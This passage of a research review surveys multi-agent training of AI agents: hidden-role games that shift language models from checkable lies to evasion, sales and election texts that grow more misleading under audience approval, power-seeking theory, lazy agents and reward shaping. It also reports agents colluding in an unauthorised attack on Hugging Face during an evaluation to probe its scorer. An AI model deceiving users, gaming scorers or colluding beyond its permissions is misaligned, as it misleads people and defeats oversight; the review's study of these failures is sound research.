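Self-play, which had worked better than a fixed opponent in *SPIRAL*, did worse here. A model that controlled both teams reached 42.8% on the held-out games after 40 updates. Its training collapsed around update 90, and it began to produce text until it hit the length limit.

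The majority side, which has to find the hidden players, learned to work as a team. After 180 updates, 82% of its votes in the training games were for a hidden player, up from 63% after imitation. In the held-out games, the share rose from 47% to 64%. Seers announced what they had learned in 63% of their speeches, up from 35%, and the villagers voted unanimously nearly twice as often.

Some of this coordination was crude. In one game, the Seer said it seemed suspicious that two players were pushing to target Shirley. The other three villagers, including Shirley, repeated this word for word, and all four then voted out a werewolf. Near-copies of earlier speeches rose from 19% of the model's speeches after imitation to 52% after 120 updates, then fell to 24% by the end of training. Repeating a teammate is a quick way to agree on a vote, so a reward for winning favours it, even though it would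 be odd almost anywhere else.

### How the hidden players deceived

He and colleagues had another language model label the hidden players' speeches, and kept a label only if the quotation supporting it appeared in the speech. These are the shares of speeches, in per cent, that contained each kind of deception:

| | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 updates | After 240 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
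| Accusing a player known to be innocent | 17 | 22 | 34 | 40 |
| Stating a known falsehood | 20 | 13 | 8 | 7 |
| White lies, such as feigned agreement | 7 | 10 | 6 | 3 |

The figures for known falsehoods leave out Undercover, where a hidden player often has to describe the other side's word as its own.

He and colleagues conclude that training changed how the agents deceived more than how much they deceived. Other players can check a claim about how somebody voted, but not a claim that somebody seems suspicious. The reward has no term for honesty or plausibility, but lies that other players can catch are less useful for winning.

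The researchers then tested the models on AI-LieDar, a set of conversations in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a fault in a product it is selling. The judge sorted 290 conversations into three classes, shown here in per cent:

| | Truthful | Partly lies, by concealing or evading | States something false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.5 | 22.4 | 62.1 |
| After imitation | 26.2 | 27.2 | 46.6 |
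| After 180 updates | 20.8 | 39.1 | 40.1 |
| After 240 updates | 23.9 | 45.3 | 30.8 |

Between the imitation stage and the end of training, outright falsehoods fell by about 16 percentage points and partial lies rose by about 18. The share of truthful conversations did not change significantly. This setting had no teams, votes or werewolves, but it showed the same shift as the games, from statements that someone could refute to ones that are harder to disprove.

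Training on games did not create this tendency to deceive, because the untrained model already failed to be truthful in 84% of these conversations. The results also don't show whether the model deceives by preference or only when deception is useful, since the assistant still had a reason to hide the fault. To tell these apart, the researchers would need conversations in which the assistant gains nothing from hiding the fault, or loses by it. A single language model, GPT-6-Luna, both played the human and judged the conversations, so the percentages are useful mainly for comparing stages of training.

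The ability to win by deceiving did not transfer nearly as well as the style of deception. Across all six games, these were the win rates of each side, in per cent, against the training opponent and against a model that the agent had never met:

| Side and opponent | After imitation | After 180 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Majority side, against Gemma-3-27B | 44.4 | 61.1 |
| Majority side, against Qwen3.8-27B (new) | 40.8 | 57.2 |
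| Hidden side, against Gemma-3-27B | 51.9 | 74.4 |
| Hidden side, against Qwen3.8-27B (new) | 37.5 | 37.5 |

The majority side gained about as much against the new opponent as against Gemma, the training opponent. The hidden side gained 22.5 points against Gemma but nothing against the new opponent. He and colleagues suggest that the learned deception was adapted to Gemma, and that deceptive strategies might transfer only if agents train against a more varied set of opponents.

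On the hidden side, the skill was good against only one opponent, while a habit of evasion showed up in conversations with users. This is close to the opposite of what a developer would want from a game used for practice. The result comes from one main training run of one small model, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

### Competing for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied a form of competition closer to commercial use. They trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. A model wrote competing versions of each text from the same real product description, candidate biography or news article. Twenty simulated readers, played by GPT-4o-mini with different personas, then commented on the versions and chose the one they preferred. The writing models had instructions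 to stay truthful.

The first training method, rejection fine-tuning, keeps the version $m_y$ that most readers preferred, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it, and discards the other. The model then learns to make the winner more probable given the source $a$, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RFT}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(m_y \mid a)\big]$$

The second method, text feedback, adds another task. The model also learns to predict each reader's comments $t_i$ on the two versions $m_1$ and $m_2$:

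$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TFB}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RFT}} - \lambda \, \mathbb{E} \sum_{i=1}^{20} \log \pi_\theta(t_i \mid a, m_1, m_2)$$

El and Zou set λ to 1 to teach the model which parts of a text worked on the readers, since a preference alone shows only which text won.

Neither formula has a term for accuracy, and the readers judged the texts without the source material, so an invented detail could win them over without penalty. One trained model's ad described a watch case as soft silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. Another model's text gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, when the article gave it as at least 78.

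The researchers used GPT-4o to look for harmful content in texts about new products, candidates and events. The table gives the share of texts it flagged, in per cent, with the change relative to the untrained model in brackets:

| Harm | Model | Untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 (+57%) | 1.27 (+40%) |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 (+6%) | 2.60 (+14%) |
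| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 (+22%) | 7.23 (+27%) |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 (+26%) | 6.41 (+26%) |
| Populism in elections | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 (+13%) | 29.87 (+12%) |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 (+6%) | 24.97 (+9%) |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 (+139%) | 4.79 (+189%) |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 (–15%) | 5.53 (–29%) |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 (+6%) | 1.86 (+16%) |
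| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 (+27%) | 1.37 (+40%) |

Harm increased in 18 of the 20 comparisons, which is hard to attribute to chance. Many of the increases were smaller than the relative figures suggest. For example, Qwen's 57% rise in misrepresentation amounts to about five more misleading pitches per thousand. The largest absolute increase, a little over 3 percentage points, was in populism. El and Zou count populism as a harm but acknowledge that it can reflect genuine public sentiment.

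The exception is Llama's disinformation on social media, which decreased with both training methods even though readers preferred its posts to the untrained model's. After rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's sales pitches won 50.08% of comparisons with the untrained model's, practically a tie, but misrepresentation rose by more than half. A change in win rate therefore did not reliably show whether a model had become less accurate.

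The paper's abstract obscures this by pairing gains and harms from different models. It reports a 4.9% gain in vote share alongside 22.3% more disinformation, but the gain is from Llama with text feedback, and the disinformation figure is from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points.

The smallest numbers are also somewhat uncertain. People checked GPT-4o's labels on 20 examples for each harm and mostly agreed with them, though least often for unsafe encouragement. But only ten of the 20 examples were harmless, which is too few to show whether GPT-4o wrongly flags, say, 1% of harmless texts. That error rate would match the entire baseline rate of misrepresentation.

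El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated readers described by age, income and education instead of biographies. The trained models again won more often, and misrepresentation and populism again rose, by 18% and 19% on average. This time, election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by about 6%. The kinds of harm that training produced therefore depended partly on which simulated readers judged the models.

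El and Zou present competition as the cause in their paper's title and framing, but their experiment doesn't isolate its effect. Training a model alone to get high ratings from the same readers would also reward it for inventing attractive details. El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones, not with models trained to win approval without a rival. The competing versions also came from the same model, which trained for a single pass through the data, so there was no rival to adapt to and no autocurriculum. They demonstrated the effect of rewarding approval from an audience that can't check the facts, and competition is one common reason to train a model that way.

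The persuasive skill did carry over to people. Human raters saw two product descriptions and picked the one that would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained Llama's version over the untrained one's in 520 of 925 cases. El and Zou note that people with outside knowledge might penalise made-up claims, which could weaken the effect in real markets. Their harm tests used new products, candidates and articles but kept the same three writing tasks, so it remains unknown whether the models also became less truthful when nobody was choosing between their answers.

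### Resources and power

Ngo's prediction about persistent goals is more about resources and coalitions than deception. Researchers have formally studied how useful power is, but there is much less evidence that trained agents come to pursue it.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) formalises power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses a simpler definition, in which one option gives an agent more power than another if it leaves open everything the other does and more. An agent with randomly generated goals is then more than 50% likely, but not certain, to choose the more powerful option, and the probability may be only slightly above 50%. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither the informal arguments nor theorems of this kind establish a claim strong enough to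 support the case that power-seeking AI is an existential risk.

These definitions concern a single agent. Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, extended the idea to two agents moving around a grid. They measure an agent's power in a state s by how well it can expect to do from there, averaged over many random goals:

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma} \, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s) - R(s)\big]$$

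Here V(s) is the discounted return the agent expects starting from s, R(s) is the reward in s, and γ is the discount factor. A goal is a list of random rewards between 0 and 1, one for each state. An agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of 0.5, the average reward. A far-sighted agent that can reach any of n states, and stay there, heads for the best one, whose expected reward is n/(n + 1). That is 0.67 for two states and 0.9 for nine, so POWER rises with the number of states the agent can reach.

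One agent represents a human and the other an AI that learns much faster. For each random goal, the human agent learns the best policy while the AI moves at random. The researchers then freeze the human's policy and compute the AI's best response to it. They then compute both agents' POWER in every state and check whether states that are good for one are bad for the other.

The two agents were usually in conflict over POWER, even when their goals were unrelated. On a 3 × 3 grid, the correlation between their POWER was about –0.5. The conflict disappeared only when the correlation between their goals reached about 0.2.

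In a larger maze, Harris and Suo stopped the agents from occupying the same cell. This reduced conflict between short-sighted agents, because both did better by keeping apart, but increased it between far-sighted ones. The far-sighted AI's POWER was highest where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. This advantage appeared fairly abruptly as the AI's planning horizon increased.

Harris described the series of experiments as "direct experimental evidence for the instrumental convergence thesis". That is a strong claim for a calculation on small grids, and the later post more modestly describes its evidence as anecdotal rather than systematic. The set-up also favours conflict in two ways. The human can't adapt once the AI has learned, and every combination of the two agents' positions has its own random reward, so nearly every goal an agent can have depends partly on where the other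 agent is. Two foragers that cared only about food would have much less to fight over unless food was scarce.

More importantly for Ngo's prediction, the researchers gave the agents their goals and then worked out what would serve those goals. Their results suggest that being able to trap a rival is useful for many goals, but this method can't test whether training would make an agent value that ability for its own sake.

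Experiments with trained agents provide little evidence about it either. Agents in Gathering can seize resources by tagging others, but they fire at the rates one would expect if they only wanted apples. The nearest thing to power in the hidden-role games is control over the vote. After imitation, 8% of the majority side's speeches called for a vote against a named player. This rose to 32% after 180 updates but fell to 14% after 240, while the side's votes in the training games kept getting more accurate. An agent that had come to value directing others would have had no reason to make these calls less often. The drop makes more sense if the calls were a tactic that the team needed less once its members voted together anyway, though this is one measure from one run.

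A drive for power also has little chance to develop in these games. Werewolves players keep nothing when a game ends, and El and Zou's models start each text from scratch. An agent that hoarded resources or collected allies would gain nothing in either setting, so the absence of hoarding isn't evidence against Ngo's prediction.

### Goals, habits or tactics for one opponent

Longer training made He and colleagues' model worse at winning new games and at sabotaging the other team in them, which suggests that neither had become a goal of the model. In Resistance, one of the held-out games, two spies win if three missions fail, and a single "fail" card is enough to ruin a mission. The model's spies played that card 98% of the time after 180 updates but only 60% of the time after 240, and their wins fell from 52 in 60 games to 27. In Chameleon, a player who has been caught can still win by naming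 the secret word. The model's success at this fell from 92% to 37%. In one case, it correctly guessed "rabbit" at the earlier stage, but later, in the same position, it wrote "I need to eat some cheese" and guessed its own clue.

Over the same period, the model kept improving at the games it trained on. It also became more formulaic, reusing the same sentence templates across games twice as often as before. It was perfecting routines for its training games while losing competence outside them. This fits a set of habits much better than a goal, because goal misgeneralization would have left the model competent in the new games.

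Elsewhere the learned behaviour looks more like tactics suited to a particular opponent or audience. The stubborn negotiators did well against the model they had trained with but badly against people. The hidden players' extra wins depended on facing Gemma. In El and Zou's experiment, election disinformation rose with one simulated audience but did not rise on average with another. The shift towards evasion in AI-LieDar is the best evidence that something learned in the game persists outside it, but a habit of avoiding refutable statements is enough to explain the shift. No study has shown any of these agents deceiving, attacking or seeking control when doing so lowered its own reward.

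Few of the experiments gave them the opportunity, however, so the results can't rule out such goals. The trained language models were also small, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. A few hundred updates on party games are a weak test of Ngo's prediction, which assumes a long period of competition.

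## Which goals cooperation favours: the evidence

Agents that share a reward gain nothing by deceiving or attacking one another, but a shared reward doesn't by itself make them care about their partners. Suppose two foragers both get a point whenever either collects an item, and one stops to free the other from a trap. It may have done so for the partner's sake, or because a free partner collects more items. The return is the same either way, so training doesn't favour one motive over the other.

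To separate them, an experimenter would need a situation where the partner's interests and the team's score diverge. For example, the partner could have a second food count that earns reward only for the partner. Suppose the agent has had the chance to learn what this count is for and can add to it by giving up a few team points. If the agent values only the team's score, it should not add to the count.

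Without such a test, an observer can easily mistake simpler habits for care. An agent can earn a shared reward by following a competent partner, leaving the work to that partner, or relying on a convention that only the two of them know. It can do any of these while ignoring or harming everyone outside the team. The generous agents of Wang and colleagues differ because evolution gave them an internal reward that could depend on what each of the other players earned.

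### Following a partner

The clearest example of an agent that relied too much on a partner comes from DeepMind. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) introduced the agent, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) analysed what it had learned.

The agent moved around a simulated 3D world that contained obstacles and coloured spheres. It had to visit the spheres in an order that changed randomly between episodes. It earned reward for reaching the correct next sphere and lost reward for reaching a wrong one, so finding the order by trial and error meant losing reward. It could observe the rewards it had received so far. In some episodes, a scripted expert bot visited the spheres in the right order, though it could drop out partway through.

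The agent was rewarded only for its own visits, so it shared no reward with the expert bot and earned nothing for staying near it. An extra training term made the agent predict the bot's position, though, which gave it a reason to track the bot. The agent learned to follow the bot, remember the order of visits, and continue on its own after the bot had gone.

Shah and colleagues then tested the agent with non-expert bots that stayed for the whole episode. One, the "anti-expert", visited the spheres in the worst possible order. The agent followed it anyway and kept losing reward. Its total was far below the 0 or 1 it would usually have earned by standing still or moving at random.

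The agent failed because it pursued the wrong goal, not because it lacked skill. With the anti-expert, it still avoided obstacles, kept up with the bot and reached one sphere after another, but it followed the bot's route, which had led to reward throughout training and now led to penalties. By contrast, when Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent.

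Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization more strictly than Langosco and colleagues do. They require that the agent could have achieved the intended goal in the new situation, and they count it as capable of a task if a little more training would make it good at that task. It is less certain that the agent meets this stricter definition. It could observe its penalties, so in principle it could easily have worked out that it was visiting the wrong spheres. But it also needed to be able to abandon a demonstration and explore, and the bots in training had never given it a reason to. The agent may partly have lacked the skill of telling a good guide from a bad one. Training it briefly with bad guides would help to settle this, since a quick improvement would mean it had been capable all along.

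*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* reports that the agent repeated an incorrect path even after the expert bot had left. Its goal was probably not to stay near the bot, since that would have given it no reason to repeat the path. "Copy the demonstration" describes its behaviour better, though it is unclear what the agent copied. It may have memorised a route through space or the order of the spheres. To distinguish the two, the paper suggests moving the spheres when the bot leaves while keeping their order the same.

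The agent's developers proposed training with a wider range of bots, so that the agent would learn to copy selectively. This resembles placing the coin at random in CoinRun. Shah and colleagues found that more varied training worked there, but warn that it is hard to anticipate every relevant kind of variety before an agent is in use.

Language models can pick up a similar habit from a handful of examples, without any reward. Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, ten dialogues in which a computer asked a user for two unknown values and then evaluated an expression. Gopher did well on new expressions with one or three unknowns. But when it had to evaluate 6 + 2, with no unknowns, it first asked the user "What's 6?" and then answered 8. Every example had included unknowns, so the examples fit both "ask for what you need" and "ask before answering"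 equally well.

### Leaving the work to others

When a team shares one reward, a policy-gradient algorithm such as REINFORCE weights every agent's actions by the team's return, regardless of which agent earned it. If one agent stood still while the others succeeded, the update makes that agent more likely to stand still again.

Whether the agent ends up idle depends on how much more reward the team gets when that agent works. Suppose agents A and B each receive a reward of 1 if at least one of them collects an item. B always tries and succeeds 80% of the time. A is a beginner that succeeds 10% of the time when it tries.

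| What A does | Chance that the team gets the reward |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 |
| Tries, as a beginner | 1 – 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.82 |
| Tries, but gets in B's way and lowers B's success to 70% | 1 – 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.73 |
| Tries, after practising until it is as good as B | 1 – 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96 |

In the second row, trying is better than doing nothing by only 0.02. The return from a single episode has a standard deviation of about 0.4, so A would need around 800 episodes of each choice to bring the standard error of the difference down to 0.02. In the third row, doing nothing is better, so training steers A towards it, and A never gets the practice that would have taken the team to 0.96.

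A and B have identical interests in this example, and at A's current level the team does better if A keeps out of the way, so A is not exploiting B. This differs from free-riding in a mixed-motive game such as Cleanup, where players gain individually by leaving the cleaning to others.

The problem gets worse as the team grows. If any one success is enough and each agent j succeeds with probability $s_j$, the team's gain from agent i's effort is

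$$s_i \prod_{j \neq i} (1 - s_j)$$

If each agent independently succeeds 80% of the time, the probability that an agent succeeds while all its partners fail is 0.8 for an agent working alone, 0.16 with one partner, 0.032 with two and about 0.001 with four. Training gives an agent less incentive to contribute when its partners are better.

If a team scores only when all its members succeed, one idle agent reduces the return to zero, so success never reinforces idleness. Free-riding is therefore most likely when agents can do each other's work.

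### Lazy agents in language-model teams

Earlier work on multi-agent reinforcement learning described "lazy agents", mostly in settings where agents act at the same time. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found them in pairs of language-model agents that take turns to solve mathematics problems. The researchers had expected turn-taking to discourage laziness, because each contribution affects everything that follows.

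In ReMA, an existing training method, one agent plans and checks progress while the other carries out the steps, and both receive the same reward for the final answer. After training, the second agent often returned a blank response or repeated what the planner had written, and the planner did nearly all the reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues measured each agent's contribution by blocking the model's attention to one step and recording how much its predictions for the next step changed. Both agents had substantial influence before training. During ReMA training, the second agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. A prompt that discouraged trivial replies restored some of the second agent's influence, so the agent still had some ability to contribute.

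The two agents were one network with two different prompts, so calling one of them lazy describes how the network divided the work, not a motive.

Free-riding on a shared reward is also only part of the cause. ReMA's training objective divides each turn's update by the number of turns in the conversation:

$$g_t = \frac{1}{T} Z_t$$

Here T is the number of turns, and $Z_t$ is what turn t would contribute without the division. If a two-turn conversation and a four-turn conversation both reach the right answer, and their turns are otherwise alike, each turn in the shorter one gets twice the weight. Early in training, conversations with a lazy agent tended to be shorter, so the objective reinforced laziness more strongly than real collaboration that was equally successful.

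Zhang and colleagues add that when both conversations fail, the shorter one gets the smaller penalty. Their formula implies the opposite, because dividing by a smaller number makes negative updates larger too. The division therefore favours short conversations only when they succeed, so its overall effect depends on how often lazy conversations succeed.

Their remedy, Dr. MAMR, makes three changes. It removes the division by T. It adds a reward for steps that influence the next one, averaged over similar steps in other conversations so that the estimate depends less on wording. It also lets the second agent discard its earlier answers and start again, with a reward that depends on whether this made a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely. These are the average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks, in per cent:

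| | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, trained alone | 55.1 | 58.1 |
| Two agents, prompted but not trained | 50.2 | 55.4 |
| Two agents, trained with ReMA | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| Two agents, trained with Dr. MAMR | 58.4 | 62.5 |

The pair of agents trained with ReMA scored higher on average than the untrained pair, even as one of the agents stopped contributing. The trained pair still did worse than a single agent trained alone, as one would expect if the second agent was mostly adding noise. A developer who saw only the pair's improved score would have concluded that the agents were learning to work together.

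Only part of Dr. MAMR's improvement comes from reducing laziness. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the 7B model scored 42.6% with ReMA and 52.3% with the full Dr. MAMR method. The score fell to 47.9% with the division by T left in, 45.3% without the reward for influence, and 50.6% without restarts. All three changes helped, and the reward for influence helped most. With Dr. MAMR, both agents' influence grew during training.

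However, an agent can influence its partner without helping it, since a confident mistake can change the partner's next step as much as a useful correction does. The reward for correct final answers limits this problem, but the extra reward gives the second agent a reason to influence its partner rather than to care how its partner does.

### Conventions and company

Agents that do share the work may be able to do so only with the partners they trained with. In the matching game from the first section, a pair that trains together will settle on A or on B and earn 10 every time. If half of all pairs settle on A and half on B, two players from different pairs match only half the time. They average 5, the same as players who choose at random, and this problem could not have been detected from either pair's training reward.

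Partners can also earn a joint reward without doing much for each other. In Wolfpack, which Leibo and colleagues introduced alongside Gathering, two wolves hunt a prey animal. When one touches the prey, both receive a group reward if the other is within a certain distance. The researchers varied the size of this reward and the distance, and more captures involved both wolves when either was larger.

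The wolves, like the agents that fired beams in Gathering, had learned behaviour that the rules rewarded. Increasing the distance within which partners count may also have raised the number of joint captures automatically, because it includes partners that would previously have been too far away. A nearby wolf gets the reward whether or not it helped to catch the prey, so the game rewards being close to a partner when the prey is caught. The game provides no evidence that either wolf would help the other if the group reward were removed.

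Leibo and colleagues also paired policies that had learned to cooperate with policies that hadn't, and concluded that both games have the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a cooperator paired with a defector does worst. Habits that work well between partners who trained together can therefore lower an agent's reward when it is paired with a stranger. Some changes to the set-up, however, made cooperation more likely in one game and less likely in the other.

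### Strangers and people

DeepMind built a set of tests for how agents treat strangers. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) presented about 85 test scenarios, covering situations that seem to call for trust, forgiveness, reciprocity and an understanding of deception. Agents train together in a game, then play it without further training in a group that usually mixes familiar agents with strangers. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that the physical setting stays familiar so that the tests isolate the effect of unfamiliar agents.

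This design can reveal free-riding that a team's own score would hide. Melting Pot's version of Cleanup has seven players, and somebody has to leave the orchard to clean the river. Two of them might always clean while the other five learn only to pick apples. The group would do well in training, and all seven would look cooperative. But if the five pickers then joined two strangers who don't clean either, the apples would stop growing.

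The same situation could help show what the cleaners value. A cleaner that wants apples might stop cleaning for strangers who never take a turn, since it could do better by picking the remaining apples. A cleaner that has only learned to clean whenever the river is dirty would continue, and so would one that wants the others to have apples. Telling these last two apart would require the test described earlier, in which cleaning no longer makes apples grow.

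Melting Pot tests measure how well a trained group of agents copes with unfamiliar players. An agent can cope by exploiting players who are too trusting, so passing a test doesn't show goodwill towards strangers. A poor result is also ambiguous, since an agent willing to cooperate may do badly because it follows a convention that the strangers don't know.

Researchers have continued to use these games to develop agents that adapt to unfamiliar players. *RPM* (2022) trained agents in six of them for 200 million frames each and tested each set of agents in a scenario it hadn't trained on. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) also used six, including Cleanup, Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma. In one of its games, eight identical-looking players must agree on which of three colours to collect, and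 they are joined by newcomers who don't know the existing convention.

Geles and colleagues recently trained drones to race against each other. Drones that had trained only against one another coped much worse with new opponents than those that had trained against a varied pool of opponents.

People are a harder test than unfamiliar agents, because they differ from one another and change their minds during a game. Lewis and colleagues' bargaining agents, trained against a frozen model, did slightly worse with people than agents trained only to imitate people. The cultural-transmission agent learned without any human data, and its developers tested it with only one person, a member of the study team. This test shows that the agent can follow a human guide, but one person is too few to show that it can follow people in general. A person could presumably exploit it by leading it astray, as the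 anti-expert did.

### The edge of the team

A shared reward counts only the results of the players who share it. In the hidden-role games, for example, the reward for winning reinforced both coordinated voting and deception of the other team. Training against an opposing team can reinforce harm to outsiders along with help for teammates. If training includes no outsiders, the reward does not determine how agents will treat them.

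Agents may also cooperate with other agents that their developers never put on their team. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, and that they also had a general inclination to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own tasks to help the group, though some of those believed their chances of passing were already ruined. METR did not investigate how training produced this behaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the start of the unauthorised communication to generalisation from multi-agent training. A separate OpenAI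 technical report adds that agents improvised such collaboration in rare cases during training, which then reinforced it. Joint training therefore probably played a part, but the evidence for this is OpenAI's analysis of its own training runs.

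## Rewarding the intended skill directly

A developer who wants agents to work out what others believe could reward a measurable sign of that skill, instead of rewarding food or wins and hoping the skill appears. Researchers have long added extra rewards to speed up learning, a practice called reward shaping, and they found early that these rewards can teach unintended behavior. In a 1998 experiment, an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle earned extra reward for progress towards a goal. It learned to ride in a loop and earned the reward again on every lap.

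### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of this kind to extra rewards of the wrong form. In the right form, the designer first chooses a potential Φ(s), a number that estimates how promising each state s is. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

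where γ is the discount factor that the agent already uses. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted extras add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential in between cancels. If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of the episode, only –Φ(s₀) is left. That depends on where the agent started and not on anything it did. Every policy loses the same amount, so the best policy is still the best.

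A reward for communicating shows what happens otherwise. Suppose that a forager has 60 steps, and that at each step it can either move or send a message. An item of food is worth 1 point. Fetching one takes ten moves without help, or one message and five moves if the message tells a partner where to meet. The table compares three policies under the food reward alone, with a flat bonus of 0.25 per message, and with a potential-based bonus:

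| Policy | Items | Messages | Food only | Flat bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never sends a message | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Sends one message per item | 10 | 10 | 10 | 12.5 | 10 |
| Only sends messages | 0 | 60 | 0 | 15 | 0 |

With the flat bonus, the best policy is to send messages for the whole episode and collect no food. The potential-based version uses no discounting and sets Φ to 0.25 while the partner knows where to meet and to 0 otherwise. A message that informs the partner earns 0.25, but repeating it earns nothing because the partner already knows. The forager loses the 0.25 when the pair collects the item or the episode ends. The bonus still helps the forager learn, because it gives feedback on a useful message immediately instead of five moves later.

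Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give a quick test for the undiscounted case: the extra rewards must add up to zero around any cycle that returns to the same state. The flat bonus fails this test whenever a forager can send a message and return to the same state. With a flat bonus below 0.2, the second policy would still have scored highest, but that threshold depends on how long food takes to fetch, which the designers of an open-ended world wouldn't know. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* proves that potential-based additions never change the best policy, and that any other addition, apart from simple rescaling of the reward, may change it unless the designer knows more about the task.

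Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* considers learners that estimate how good each action is in each state. A learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose estimates start out higher by the potential Φ(s). Further experience can correct these starting estimates, so the potential doesn't have to be accurate.

With several learners, each agent's best policy depends on what the others do, so the usual goal is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) showed that potential-based shaping leaves a game's equilibria unchanged, however many of the agents receive it. This is because each agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem when the other agents'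 policies are fixed, so the earlier argument applies.

Shaping can still change which equilibrium the agents reach. Two foragers might do equally well by always meeting in clearing A or always meeting in clearing B. A potential that is higher near A makes both explore A first, so they are more likely to settle there. Devlin and Kudenko confirmed in experiments that shaping can alter the joint policy agents learn. Earlier applications had found that a good potential made agents more likely to reach a better equilibrium. The proofs assumed that a state's potential never changes, a limitation that Devlin and Kudenko addressed in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2012).

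These results mean that a potential-based skill reward, which is provably harmless, can help agents find a skill sooner but can't make the skill worth more than the food or wins it brings. If bluffing is the best way to win a game, it will still be the best way after shaping. An extra reward without that form can make agents practise a skill further than the game requires, but it may also reinforce something other than the skill. Developers in the position of Ngo's researchers might accept some loss of food, which they never wanted for its own sake. But they need an extra reward that tracks the skill closely, which the flat bonus for messages didn't do.

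### Rewarding messages that matter

Two proposals from 2019 were more selective about which messages deserve a reward. In *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Eccles and colleagues gave agents one incentive for signalling and another for listening. The signalling incentive relies on the mutual information between a message m and what its sender observes, x:

$$I(m; x) = H(m) - H(m \mid x)$$

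H(m) measures how varied the messages are overall, and H(m | x) measures how varied they are when the observation stays the same. If food is equally likely to be in any of four places and the sender uses a different word for each, the mutual information I is 2 bits. If the sender repeats one word or picks words at random, I is zero. The listening incentive favours an agent whose choices change when the message is removed.

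Jaques and colleagues, in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded an agent k for its causal influence on the others:

$$c^k = \sum_{j \ne k} D_{\text{KL}}\Big[\, p(a^j \mid a^k, s^j) \;\Big\|\; \sum_{\tilde a} p(a^j \mid \tilde a, s^j)\, p(\tilde a \mid s^j) \Big]$$

The first distribution describes what agent j does in situation s^j, given the action k took. The second describes what j would do on average over all the actions k might have taken instead. The divergence D_KL is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. Each agent's full reward is a weighted sum of this term and its ordinary reward from the game.

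Suppose that a partner goes left with probability 0.9 when the forager calls and 0.1 when it doesn't, and that the forager calls half the time. On average the partner goes left half the time, so the influence of a call is

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37$$

If the forager calls at every step, its influence is zero because there is no alternative to compare with, so this reward doesn't encourage constant calling. But a call that sends the partner into a trap scores the same 0.37 as a call that sends it to food, and only the ordinary reward can favour the second. The signalling incentive has a similar gap, because a forager could earn it by accurately reporting something irrelevant. Jaques and colleagues tested their reward in Cleanup and Harvest, where groups trained with it collected more in total.

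Researchers have since tried such rewards on language models. According to He and colleagues, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) rewarded messages for their influence on other agents in a game based on Among Us, and Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewarded utterances for their persuasive impact.

### Winning as the only reward in six games

The most detailed comparison of outcome and skill rewards is a preprint from October 2026. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, first trained a model in six hidden-role games with a reward of 1 if its side won and 0 if it lost. The model controlled one player and took different roles from game to game. Fixed language models played everyone else. These are the approximate shares of games that its side won:

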